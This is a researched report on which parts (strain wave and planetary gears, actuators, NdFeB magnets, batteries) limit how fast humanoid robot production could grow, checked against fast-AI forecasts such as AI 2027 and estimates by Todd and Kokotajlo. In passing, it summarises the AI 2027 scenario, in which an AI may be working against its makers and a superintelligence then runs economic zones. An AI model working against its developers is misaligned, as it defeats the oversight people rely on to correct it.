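# Component Bottlenecks in Scaling Up Humanoid Robot Production: Magnets, Actuators, Gearboxes and Batteries

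## What is inside a humanoid robot, and which parts are hard to make?

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, usually with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, so that it can work in buildings and with tools designed for people. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with about 570,000 robotic arms.

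In some forecasts of advanced AI, the number of humanoid robots climbs into the millions within a few years. Final assembly probably wouldn't prevent that. Since March 2026, Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision have run a line in the Chinese city of Foshan that assembles one humanoid every 30 minutes, according to the patent-data company Patsnap, and the supply of actuators, gearboxes and magnets limits its output. An actuator is the powered unit that moves a joint. *Draft* (Nguyen, Coelho and Kim, 2026), a paper on a robot-design program of that name, surveyed published designs and found that actuators make up a median 54 percent of a humanoid's mass.

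### One joint, from battery to limb

A humanoid's knee gets its energy from lithium-ion cells, typically in the torso. One cell gives about 3.7 volts, so makers connect a dozen or more in series. The pack in the prototype of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, held 2.3 kilowatt-hours at 52 volts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022). That voltage works out to 14 cells in series.

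The battery pack supplies direct current to the motor drive, a circuit board of fast switches. The drive powers the motor's copper coils in sequence, creating a rotating magnetic field that pulls the rotor's permanent magnets around with it. A central computer keeps updating the drives. In the two-armed research robot described in *AthenaZero* (2026), it sends new position, speed and torque commands a thousand times a second.

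The motor spins fast but weakly, so it moves the shin through either a reducer, which is a gearbox that makes the rotation slower and stronger, or a screw, which turns rotation into a straight push. An encoder reads the angle of the shaft. The robot needs this reading to time the drive's switching and to place its foot.

Many joints also contain a torque sensor, which measures how hard the joint is pushing, usually from the tiny twist of a metal part under load. Some designs omit it when the gears have little friction, because the motor current is then almost proportional to the output torque. *X2-N* (2026) uses this approach in a humanoid with wheels on its legs. The sensor is harder to omit with a high-ratio gearbox, where friction makes motor current a less accurate measure of torque.

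The unit's remaining parts are bearings and a housing. Manufacturers increasingly combine the motor, gearbox, drive electronics, torque sensing and cooling in a single module, according to *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) by the consultancy Roland Berger.

### Why a light limb needs strong magnets and precise gears

Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (Nm). A push of one newton at the end of a one-metre lever makes 1 Nm. Power, measured in watts, is torque multiplied by the speed of rotation, so the same power can turn a joint slowly with high torque or quickly with low torque.

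Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, compiled what the joints of a 75 kg adult do. A knee needs about 75 Nm on the stairs and 225 to 255 Nm when the person lifts a box from the floor. An ankle produces 90 to 143 Nm as it pushes off in a walk, and turns at up to 8 to 12 radians a second, or roughly 75 to 115 revolutions a minute. (The two peaks cannot fall at the same instant. 90 Nm at 8 radians a second would be 720 watts, and the ankle delivers at most about 260.)

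A bare motor that fits inside a leg falls far short of this. Its torque follows from its geometry:

$$\tau_m = 2\pi\sigma r^2 \ell$$

Here $r$ is the rotor's radius, $\ell$ is its length, and $\sigma$ is the sideways magnetic pull per square metre of its surface. The surface area is $2\pi r\ell$. Multiplying it by $\sigma$ gives the force, and multiplying that force by $r$ gives the torque. A motor with a rotor 3 cm in radius and 2 cm long, and a pull of 20,000 newtons per square metre, produces about 2.3 Nm. The knee needs 33 times that torque on the stairs.

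Stronger magnets raise $\sigma$. With the same coils and current, a magnet with half the field gives half the torque, and the designer has to make the rotor twice as long, or 41 percent wider, to restore it. More current also raises $\sigma$, but it heats the motor and strains the electronics. Designers therefore almost always choose neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets, the strongest type in commercial use.

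Gears supply the rest of the torque. A reducer with ratio $N$ divides speed by $N$ and multiplies torque by $N$, minus some loss to friction. The four actuators built for *X2-N* show this trade-off. The last column gives torque density, the peak torque per kilogram of actuator.

| Actuator | Where it sits | Mass | Gear ratio | Peak torque | Peak speed | Torque density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
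| R90 | Hip, knee, waist, shoulder pitch | 990 g | 16 | 120 Nm | 105 rpm | 121 Nm/kg |
| R57 | Shoulder roll | 370 g | 40 | 30 Nm | 110 rpm | 81 Nm/kg |
| R52 | Arm yaw, ankle roll | 360 g | 36 | 20 Nm | 130 rpm | 56 Nm/kg |
| R52-U | Elbow, ankle pitch | 410 g | 72 | 40 Nm | 65 rpm | 98 Nm/kg |

The R52-U has twice the gear ratio of the R52, which doubles the torque and halves the speed while adding only 50 grams to the actuator. However, higher gearing also makes the joint harder to move from outside. When the ground or a person pushes back on the limb, the push has to spin up the rotor through the gears. At a gear ratio of $N$, the rotor's inertia is multiplied by $N^2$ at the joint, which is a factor of 100 at a ratio of 10 and 10,000 at a ratio of 100. Sunbeam argues that a joint with very high gearing can have a high torque rating and still respond too slowly for safe contact.

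Gear ratios vary widely in real products. Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 114 actuators with ratios from 6 to 161 and found that mass grows roughly as torque to the power of two thirds. By their fit, an actuator for a 75 Nm knee weighs about 1.2 kg and one for a 250 Nm knee about 2.6 kg. For a given torque, the gear ratio made hardly any difference to the weight. A designer who is short of high-ratio gearboxes can therefore use a bigger motor with a simpler gearbox and add little mass. But a bigger motor will generally need more magnet material, which shifts part of the shortage from gearboxes to magnets.

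Torque density matters because the robot has to carry its own actuators. Making the hand 1 kg heavier adds about 6 Nm to the load on the shoulder when the arm is stretched out 60 cm. The shoulder then needs a bigger actuator, and the hips and knees need bigger ones to carry the added weight. Designers therefore move weight toward the torso. The MIT Humanoid, a research robot, has around 75 percent of its mass there, according to the survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025). *AthenaZero* also puts the motor drives in the torso and runs cables out to the limbs.

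The gears must be precise as well as strong. Free play between the teeth, called backlash, lets the fingertips move, and the longer the arm, the more they move. *AthenaZero* gives a backlash of at most 0.0008 radians for its gearsets. At the end of a 60 cm arm, that allows up to about half a millimetre of movement from one joint, and every other joint adds more.

### Rotary and linear actuators, and how many a robot needs

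A rotary actuator combines a motor with a reducer and turns the joint directly. A linear actuator combines a motor with a screw and pushes or pulls on a lever beside the joint, much as a muscle does. In Optimus, rotary actuators drive joints such as the shoulders, and linear actuators drive joints such as the knees and elbows, according to *How do Tesla Bot Actuators actually work* by Firgelli, an actuator vendor.

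If the screw acts 5 cm from the axis of the knee, it must exert 5,000 newtons to produce 250 Nm of torque, which is about the weight of half a tonne. In 2022, Tesla's engineers showed a video of one of their actuators lifting a half-ton concert grand piano, according to Robotics 24/7's *Tesla Shares More Details About Optimus Humanoid Robot* (2022). For such loads, makers use planetary roller screws, in which threaded rollers around the shaft share the force. Knees don't have to use these screws, though, and those in the table above are rotary.

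Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more for its current hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026). The 50 covers both hands. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* lists 22 independent movements in the hand and three in the forearm, or 25 per side, and the fan site TeslaMagz, citing a Tesla patent, also reports 25 actuators per arm. Denain and Rivière give roughly 50 "per hand", which looks like a mistake. The hand actuators sit in the forearm and pull the fingers by cable, again to keep the far end of the limb light.

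The 2022 prototype had the same 28 in the body but only six in each hand. The total rose from 40 to 78 in about four years, entirely because of the hands.

Other robots fit the pattern. According to the blog Robots in Life, Unitree's G1, a small Chinese humanoid, has 23 joints and XPENG's Iron has 82. Roland Berger puts a typical robot at 25 to 35 actuators plus tendon-driven hands. (Joint and actuator counts differ somewhat, since one motor can bend several finger joints.) The human body is similar, with 68 of the 110 independent movements in Sunbeam's inventory in the fingers and toes. Any estimate of how many parts a million humanoids would need therefore depends largely on what it assumes about their hands.

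Hands are also causing trouble in production. Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August 2026, but the hands were fragile and suppliers could not maintain quality at volume, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

### What the parts cost

The bill of materials is the list of a robot's parts with their quantities and costs. McKinsey puts the total at roughly $30,000 to $150,000 per robot today and divides it as follows:

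| Part of the robot | Share of the bill of materials |
|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% |
| Sensing and perception | 10–20% |
| Computers and control | 10–15% |
| Structure | 5–10% |
| Batteries | 5–10% |

Other parts, such as wiring and cooling, make up the rest. The ranges are wide enough that a robot's actuators could cost anywhere from $12,000 to $90,000. The ranking is more reliable than the figures, because other estimates agree with it. Roland Berger's model of an advanced robot in 2035 has $11,000 of components, including $4,000 for body actuators and $1,400 for hands, which together make up just under half. The robot maker Humanoid, citing the market-research firm Interact Analysis, puts the actuators' share above 50 percent in simple models and above 30 percent in elaborate ones, where dexterous hands and better sensors account for more of the cost.

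The widely cited long-term target is a bill of materials below $20,000 per robot. If actuators still made up half of that, the 78 in an Optimus would have to average less than $130 each. Manufacturers don't reach such prices by building a few thousand units with hand-finished gears, so lowering costs is closely tied to raising production volume.

### Parts that cars already use

Other industries already make some of this hardware on a very large scale. Electric cars use lithium-ion cells, permanent-magnet motors, power electronics and bearings, so robot makers can turn to suppliers that already have the machines, trained staff and a proven production process. Each robot also needs far less battery capacity than a car. One electric car with a 60 kWh battery holds as much storage as 26 robots with the 2022 Optimus pack. McKinsey therefore rates cells, motors, power electronics and standard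 bearings as low-risk, although they still need to be adapted and certified for robots.

Strain wave gears (compact reducers built around a thin, flexing toothed cup), planetary roller screws and six-axis force sensors have no such parent industry. McKinsey lists all of them as high-risk for similar reasons: few suppliers, specialised machines, slow precision work, and long qualification, the testing a buyer requires before it accepts a part from a new source. Suppliers also will not pay for a dedicated production line while orders are small, and orders stay small because parts from small lines are expensive. A large, credible jump in demand would lead suppliers to invest, but the new lines would still take time to build.

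On Tesla's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla could buy wheels and other ordinary parts for its cars from existing suppliers, according to a transcript from AllMind. On Optimus, he said, "everything on the robot is new", which makes production proportionally harder to ramp up. Musk has an interest in explaining delays this way, but a comparison of the two machines supports his explanation. A Tesla car has two drive units, according to the Robotics 24/7 report, so a million robots with 78 actuators each would need as many actuators as 39 million cars have drive units. Most of those actuators would be far smaller than anything a car plant makes.

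Humanoid robots use the same NdFeB magnets that cars use in large amounts, but McKinsey still puts these magnets in the high-risk group because China does about 90 percent of the processing and has restricted exports. Sharing a part with a big industry helps robot makers only if new buyers can get it.

### The component ceiling

Comparing parts as different as gearboxes and cameras requires a common measure. Denain and Rivière use the number of robots the world could build each year if all current output of a component went to robots. This number can be called a component ceiling.

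$$\text{component ceiling} = \frac{\text{world output per year}}{\text{number needed per robot}}$$

The example robot uses six precision planetary gearboxes, in which small gears circle a central one. The world makes about 3 million of these gearboxes a year, enough for about 500,000 robots. It makes enough servo motors for about 4.5 million robots, but each robot needs both parts, so the supply of gearboxes limits how many can be built.

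Even 500,000 robots is an overestimate, because other industries already buy these gearboxes and would keep buying them. If they kept 80 percent of the output, the remaining 600,000 gearboxes would be enough for 100,000 robots. Robot makers could outbid some of those customers, but taking gearboxes from makers of factory arms and machine tools would limit the equipment available to build more robots. Gearbox sizes also differ, and a plant tooled for hip gearboxes can't readily switch to making finger gearboxes.

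Other errors make the ceilings too low. Public data on output are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think their production figures are probably too low for several components, including servo motors. The ceilings also reflect only current output, so they rise as suppliers build new lines.

The denominator is no more certain than the numerator. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, calls it "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robot components, in part because there is no standard bill of materials. The robot in the example is fairly simple and doesn't have very dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if much of the industry moved to hands as complex as Tesla's, though their figure for those hands appears to be double the real count.

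## How many robots do the fast AI scenarios call for, and how soon?

Robot makers today need far fewer gearboxes than 500,000 humanoids a year would require, but they would need far more than that in a short-lag scenario, a forecast in which mass production of capable robots follows superhuman AI within a year or two. These forecasts differ considerably in how many robots they involve and in what they count as a robot.

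### A million robots a month in *AI 2027*

The most detailed short-lag scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story. A fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027. That October, a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. The story then splits into two endings, and robots arrive quickly in both.

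In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and by December 2027 it has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones, where the governments waive ordinary regulation and AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who lost their jobs move to the zones, and the AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year.

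Robot production grows faster in the "slowdown" ending, in which the company shuts down the suspect AI and builds safer ones. The two countries announce their zones in February 2028. *AI 2027* notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so buying and converting 10 percent of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The characters then project a million robots a month by mid-2028, a couple of months after superintelligence arrives in April.

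This calculation assumes that a factory could build one robot in place of each car. On that assumption, making a million robots a month would require every car factory in the country or a great deal of new construction. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that no past conversion of assembly lines went this fast. They assume about five times the speed of the Second World War conversions because superintelligences would manage the work.

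They also estimate that the zones' robot economy would double in about a year if it were cut off from the human economy, and sooner if the two traded. The one-year estimate is based partly on how long a factory takes to produce its own weight in goods. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The factory has 4.5 million square feet of floor and should weigh under 600,000 tons, judging by the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet and weighs 365,000 tons. It therefore produces its own weight in cars in less than half a year.

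However, a car factory assembles parts made elsewhere. For output to double, the mines, steel mills, and gear and magnet plants that supply it also have to double, and the calculation leaves out their weight. *AI 2027* addresses part of this problem in a footnote, where it expects trade to matter most at the start, when the young robot economy depends on shipments from the human economy and can cannibalise it. So even in that scenario, the early robots have to be built largely from parts that existing suppliers make, or with machines taken from those suppliers.

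### What *AI 2027* counts as a robot

The million a month in *AI 2027* is a total across "general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles, specialized assembly line equipment", so humanoids are only part of it. Many of the machines cannot move around, and *AI 2027* describes these as closer to new kinds of machine tools, such as extremely precise metal printers. Others are military drones and missiles.

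The definition of "robot" makes a large difference. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 the world made about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them robot vacuum cleaners. If every drone counts as a robot, the world was already making more than a million robots a month. The forecast still isn't trivial, because the scenario's machines are meant to be far more capable than today's. But we can infer little about demand for knee gearboxes from the number of robots alone.

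Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say what share of the robots are humanoids. If one fifth were, the zones would be making 2.4 million humanoids a year at the end of 2028. Wheeled and fixed robots can also need precision gears and strong magnets, though usually fewer than a humanoid with elaborate hands. Treating all 12 million robots as humanoids therefore gives a rough upper limit on the parts this scenario requires.

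Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published AI 2027, but that their medians were somewhat later. They also wrote in the scenario that the step from a capable AI engineer to an AI that beats humans at everything, which takes most of 2027 in the story, could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. They have not changed the scenario's robot figures since publication.

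Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, Plan A, in July 2026. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In Plan A, the United States and China jointly hold AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s, and superintelligence comes in 2040. Alexander calls the scenario a wish list, so its later dates do not revise the earlier forecast. He still worries about an uncontrolled takeoff in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

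### *Situational Awareness* and robots as a software problem

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier case for a short lag in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies doing AI research might then produce superintelligence within about a year.

Aschenbrenner expected robots to follow soon afterwards, because he saw robotics as mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms. He thought robot hardware was well on the way to being solved and automated researchers could supply the missing software. He expected factories to have human managers at first, then AI managers directing human workers, and finally robots doing all the work. He imagined self-replicating robot factories spreading across the Nevada desert, and economic growth of 30 percent a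 year or more.

He did not turn this into a number of robots a year, so the essays can't be checked against the supply of parts as *AI 2027* can. Their argument is mostly about whether a capable robot can exist. Someone can accept this argument and still expect a shortage, because a working design for a hand or a hip doesn't supply the machines needed to make ten million of them. Better software would make the shortage worse at first, because it would raise demand for robots long before it led to more gear-cutting machines.

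### A billion robots a year from the car industry

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), started from demand. A humanoid cost about $100,000 in January 2025, when he wrote. He assumed costs would fall 20 percent with each doubling of output, roughly as they did for solar panels. After ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in output, the price would be near $10,000. Since a humanoid uses only about a tenth of the materials in a car, he thought the price might eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 allowing for the parts that control fine movement.

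A $10,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour in hardware. Todd expected the total cost, including maintenance and electricity, to end up below a dollar an hour once the AI became cheaper to run. Because billions of people do physical work, he thought demand at that price could quickly reach about a billion robots a year. He said this assumed robots able to replace human workers, and that clumsier ones would sell in smaller numbers.

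To see whether industry could make so many, he converted the world's car production into robots by weight:

$$\frac{90\text{ million cars} \times 1{,}500\text{ kg}}{80\text{ kg per robot}} \times 0.5 \approx 844\text{ million robots a year}$$

The factor of 0.5 allows for imperfect conversion. Todd rounded the result to a billion robots a year and guessed that converted factories could reach it "perhaps in under 5 years". Converting only half of the plants would still give more than 400 million a year.

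Cars and robots are hard to compare by weight because they contain very different parts. Much of a car is body panels, glass, seats and castings, while actuators make up just over half of a typical humanoid's mass. 844 million robots would therefore contain about 36 billion kilograms of actuators, equal to 27 percent of the weight of all the cars in Todd's calculation. Car makers have nowhere near that much capacity for making motors and precision gears.

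If all 844 million robots were built like Optimus, they would need 66 billion actuators. By comparison, 90 million electric cars with two drive units each would need 180 million drive units. Simpler robots with six planetary gearboxes each would still need about 5 billion gearboxes a year, compared with the 3 million made now.

Todd's estimate is still useful when applied to steel, floor space and assembly workers, which a converted car industry could probably supply. He presented it as an order-of-magnitude figure, asked readers with manufacturing experience to correct it, and said specialised inputs such as sensors could be a bottleneck.

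One reader of Todd's essay argued that the final factory rarely limits output. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, often filling a whole region, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The reader also argued that machines with many precise joints are still made by hand, and that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. The point about suppliers is a good one, but the 20-year estimate looks too pessimistic. It rests on a comparison with surgical robots and chip-making equipment, and on a body with 240 independent movements, about three times the number of actuators in an Optimus. Leju already assembles humanoids on a production line.

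Todd also gave much slower paths in case car factories turn out to be unsuitable. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, so an industry that doubled its output every year, as Tesla did with cars in many years, would need 17 years. At 30 percent annual growth, which some large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. He guessed that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past.

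Daniel Kokotajlo went further in response, guessing that humanoid production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence and that most of those robots would be much more sophisticated than today's. Without superintelligence but with wartime urgency, he thought the same increase might take five years, at roughly tenfold growth a year.

Kokotajlo's own historical comparison gives far fewer than a billion robots a year. By his reading, output of combat aircraft in the Second World War grew about tenfold over one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. Starting from 10,000 robots, that pattern gives about a million a year after five years. To reach a billion, a thousand times more, robot production would have to be easier to scale up than aircraft production, or demand would have to be stronger than in a world war. Kokotajlo described these figures as wild guesses,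 and the billion is best treated as one. It is also about 80 times the production rate at the end of 2028 in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, although both figures describe the world about a year after superintelligence.

### How many humanoids the world makes now

Epoch AI's estimate of about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 is close to the middle of the published counts. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same number. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), and another firm, IDC, counted around 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

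Counts for 2026 differ more. Counterpoint Research (2026) put shipments in the first half of the year above 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two other counts, from Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives IDC's count for China as more than 19,000 robots, which implies more than 24,000 worldwide.

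| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | over 13,000 | |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | about 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | | over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) |

The estimates probably differ partly because each organisation defines humanoids differently. The alliance also has a reason to prefer high numbers, since it promotes the industry. Counterpoint's figures are the most recent and fall between the extremes. It counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

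If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. That fits Counterpoint's August projection of more than 50,000 and is a little below the 60,000 in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A reasonable estimate for the year is therefore 50,000 to 60,000, more than three times the output of 2025.

Many of these robots are small and cheap. IDC's revenue figure for 2025, about $440 million, works out to roughly $24,000 per robot. AgiBot, the largest maker by IDC's count, shipped 5,200 humanoids that year, of which only 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN. Over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and recording training data, according to Counterpoint Research. A million robots fit for factory and construction work would need stronger joints, and probably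 better hands, than the robots sold today.

### Three test rates, and the doublings they require

Three production rates cover the range of these forecasts, and each component can be measured against them.

The modest scenario calls for one million humanoids a year and doesn't require superhuman AI. Omdia expects shipments to pass that level by the early 2030s, according to Fortune. TechNode gives a more cautious projection of 500,000 in 2030.

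Twelve million a year is the rate in *AI 2027* at the end of 2028, with every robot counted as a humanoid.

Todd's estimate and Kokotajlo's guess are both one billion robots a year, or about one new robot for every eight people on Earth.

How fast production must grow depends on how many humanoids are already being made when demand jumps. For a scenario in which that happens at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière assume worldwide production of about 200,000 a year by then. That still looks about right, because Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is equivalent to 64,000 a year, and if output doubles every nine months from there, it will reach about 230,000 a year at the end of 2027.

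The number of doublings needed to get from a starting rate $R_0$ to a target rate $R_1$ is

$$n = \log_2\frac{R_1}{R_0}$$

Reaching 12 million robots a year requires a 60-fold increase, so $n$ is 5.9. Doing that in twelve months means doubling output about every two months.

| Test rate | Increase from 200,000 a year | Doublings | Doubling time if reached in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million a year | 5-fold | 2.3 | 5.2 months |
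| 12 million a year | 60-fold | 5.9 | 2.0 months |
| 1 billion a year | 5,000-fold | 12.3 | 1.0 month |

Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid output doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, so reaching a million a year by the end of 2028 would require only slightly faster growth. But they warn against relying on the trend, because it started from a few hundred robots and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The early doublings took a few thousand extra sets of parts, while doubling from 6 million to 12 million a year would take millions.

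A higher starting output would help only modestly. If the world were making 400,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, reaching 12 million a year would take five doublings instead of six. A later date for superhuman AI would help more. With two extra years of growth at a doubling every nine months, the industry would start from about 1.3 million a year and need just over three doublings to reach 12 million. But if new production lines took six months to open and output stayed flat until then, all six doublings would have to happen in the remaining six months, at one a month.

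The rate at the end of the year is also higher than the number of robots built during it. With steady exponential growth from $R_0$ to $R_1$ over one year, total output is

$$\frac{R_1 - R_0}{\ln(R_1/R_0)} = \frac{12\text{ million} - 0.2\text{ million}}{\ln 60} \approx 2.9\text{ million robots}$$

Suppliers would thus have to deliver parts for about 2.9 million robots in 2028, mostly in the last few months. At six planetary gearboxes per robot, that is 17 million gearboxes, nearly six times what the world now makes in a year for all purposes.

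## Can precision gearboxes be made fast enough?

Those 2.9 million robots would need other gears besides the 17 million planetary gearboxes. Denain and Rivière's example humanoid has six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal reducers, and their figures imply that it also has 12 strain wave gears. They concluded that in a fast expansion, these reducers would run short before any other part.

### How the three types work

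A strain wave gear has three main parts: a wave generator, a thin steel cup and a rigid ring. The wave generator is an elliptical plug with a thin ball bearing around it. It sits inside the cup and bends the cup's rim into an ellipse. The ring surrounds the cup, and teeth on the outside of the rim mesh with teeth on the inside of the ring only at the two ends of the ellipse. When the motor turns the plug, these two areas of contact travel around the ring.

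The ring usually has two more teeth than the cup. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, one full turn of the plug brings the cup's 200 teeth into contact with only 200 of the ring's 202. The cup therefore ends the turn two teeth away from where it started, having rotated backwards by 2/200 of a revolution. The gear ratio is

$$N = \frac{z_{\text{cup}}}{z_{\text{ring}} - z_{\text{cup}}} = \frac{200}{202 - 200} = 100$$

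where $z$ is the number of teeth. The motor turns 100 times for each turn of the limb, and a single stage does all of this in very little space. 来福谐波's *谐波减速器产品合集* (2026), the catalogue of the Chinese gear maker Laifual, includes a model 13 mm across that weighs 7.86 grams and has a ratio of 30 to 50.

In a planetary gearbox, the motor drives a small "sun" gear. Three or more "planet" gears roll around it inside a fixed toothed ring, and the frame that holds them drives the limb. The reduction ratio is $1 + z_{\text{ring}}/z_{\text{sun}}$, where $z$ is the number of teeth, so a 20-tooth sun in a 100-tooth ring gives 6 to 1. Ratios much above 10 would need an impractically small sun, so designers put two or more stages in a row, with two 6-to-1 stages giving 36 to 1.

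In a cycloidal reducer, the motor turns an off-centre cam that rolls a lobed disc inside a ring of pins. If the disc has 39 lobes and the ring has 40 pins, each turn of the cam rotates the disc backward by one lobe, giving a reduction ratio of 39 to 1. The RV reducer, common in large factory robots, has a stage of ordinary gears before the cycloidal stage.

### Backlash, shock, life and price

The ranges below come from *行業概覽*, the industry chapter of Laifual's 2026 draft prospectus. Laifual paid China Insights Consultancy for the research. The third row converts the backlash into movement at the end of a 60 cm arm. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree.)

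| | Strain wave | Planetary | Cycloidal (RV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear ratio | 30–160 | 3–512 | 30–250 |
| Backlash | under 0.5 arcmin | 5–10 arcmin | under 1 arcmin |
| Play at the end of a 60 cm arm | under 0.09 mm | 0.9–1.7 mm | under 0.17 mm |
| Torque | 0.5–1,000 Nm | 10–10,000 Nm | 100–28,000 Nm |

Strain wave gears have little backlash because many teeth mesh at once, on opposite sides of a flexible cup, but they handle shocks less well. When a robot lands on one foot, the whole jolt passes through the cup's thin wall, and a large enough overload can crack the cup or make its teeth skip. Planetary gearboxes spread the load over several solid gears. Cycloidal reducers spread it over many lobes, which is why factory robots use these reducers in the base and shoulder. Humanoid designers therefore tend to put planetary gearboxes in the thighs and strain wave gears in the wrists, although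 the prospectus also lists strain wave gears for hips and shoulders.

The flexing also limits how long the gear lasts. The cup bends twice for every turn of the motor, so at 2,000 turns a minute it bends 2.4 billion times in 10,000 hours. *業務*, the business chapter of Laifual's prospectus, lists a life of more than 10,000 hours for the company's gears. A robot working around the clock would reach 10,000 hours in 14 months. Over the three years assumed in Todd's cost estimate, it could need three sets of gears, though gears last longer under lighter loads. A large fleet would need a steady supply of spares from the same factories that equip new robots.

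Planetary gearboxes are generally the cheapest of the three for a given torque. Chinese makers have brought down the price of strain wave gears, which used to be expensive. Laifual's average price fell from 795 yuan in 2023 to 571 yuan in 2025, or about $86, partly because it sold more small gears. The prospectus doesn't name Laifual's rivals but gives enough detail to identify them. Their sales and shipments in China imply that Leaderdrive of Suzhou charged robot makers about 960 yuan per gear and Harmonic Drive Systems of Tokyo about 1,900. The 12 gears in the example robot would cost around $1,000 at Laifual's price and $3,400 at Harmonic Drive's.

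### Making a strain wave gear

Harmonic Drive Systems has long been the largest maker of strain wave gears, which C. Walton Musser invented in the 1950s. One of its executives describes repeated rounds of machining and measuring in *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, an interview published by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

According to Laifual's prospectus, the company starts with alloy steel, which outside firms forge and turn into rough shapes. Heat treatment then has to make the steel hard enough for the teeth to resist wear without making the thin wall brittle. One of Laifual's patents combines three heat treatments for the cup. Machinists finish the cup to within 0.005 mm, which is difficult because the thin wall bends away from the cutting tool.

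Cutting the teeth used to be the slowest step in making a precision gearbox. Laifual cuts them by skiving, in which a toothed cutter and the part spin together at an angle and the cutter peels off metal continuously. The company says this reduced the machining time for core parts from two or three hours to under 15 minutes.

Other machines shape the ellipse of the wave generator. Workers then fit its flexible bearing, a ball bearing with rings thin enough to bend with the ellipse. Laifual makes many of its own bearings but buys the flexible ones, which were its largest purchase in 2023 at 7.5 million yuan, or about 65 yuan per gear sold. After assembly, each gear is tested. Laifual considers a product ready for mass production once more than 80 percent of a batch passes, so a new line may at first scrap a large share of what it makes.

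Laifual's plan for a new factory shows which steps need the most equipment. According to *未來計劃及[編纂]用途*, the prospectus chapter on how Laifual will spend the money it raises, the factory is to make 800,000 strain wave gears a year with these lines:

| Part or process | Lines | Gears a year per line | Time per gear on each line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible cups | 28 | 28,600 | 15 minutes |
| Rigid rings | 28 | 28,600 | 15 minutes |
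| Wave generators | 40 | 20,000 | 22 minutes |
| Bearings | 10 | 80,000 | 5 minutes |
| Heat treatment | 3 | 267,000 | under 2 minutes |

The last column assumes that the lines run around the clock for 300 days a year. The resulting time per cup matches the 15 minutes that Laifual claims for skiving. The wave generator is now the slowest step, but only by about seven minutes, so speeding it up would soon leave the cups and rings as the limit. The number of precision machine tools a maker can buy and run determines how fast it can produce gearboxes.

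A few specialised firms make many of these machines. Laifual's largest suppliers between 2023 and 2025 included Japanese and Swiss makers of grinding machines. Makers of different robot parts also compete for the same equipment. EMAG, a German machine-tool company, recommends the same grinder for flexible cups, cycloidal discs and roller screws.

Pressing gears into shape may avoid much of the cutting. The German car-parts and bearing maker Schaeffler makes strain wave gears this way. It says that steps that took minutes now take seconds and that the gears cost over 25 percent less, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). The company has finished validation testing and expects to be ready for volume production in 2027. Its China head, Chen Xiangbin, also presented stamping as the answer to slow machining at a conference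 covered in 张's *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (2026).

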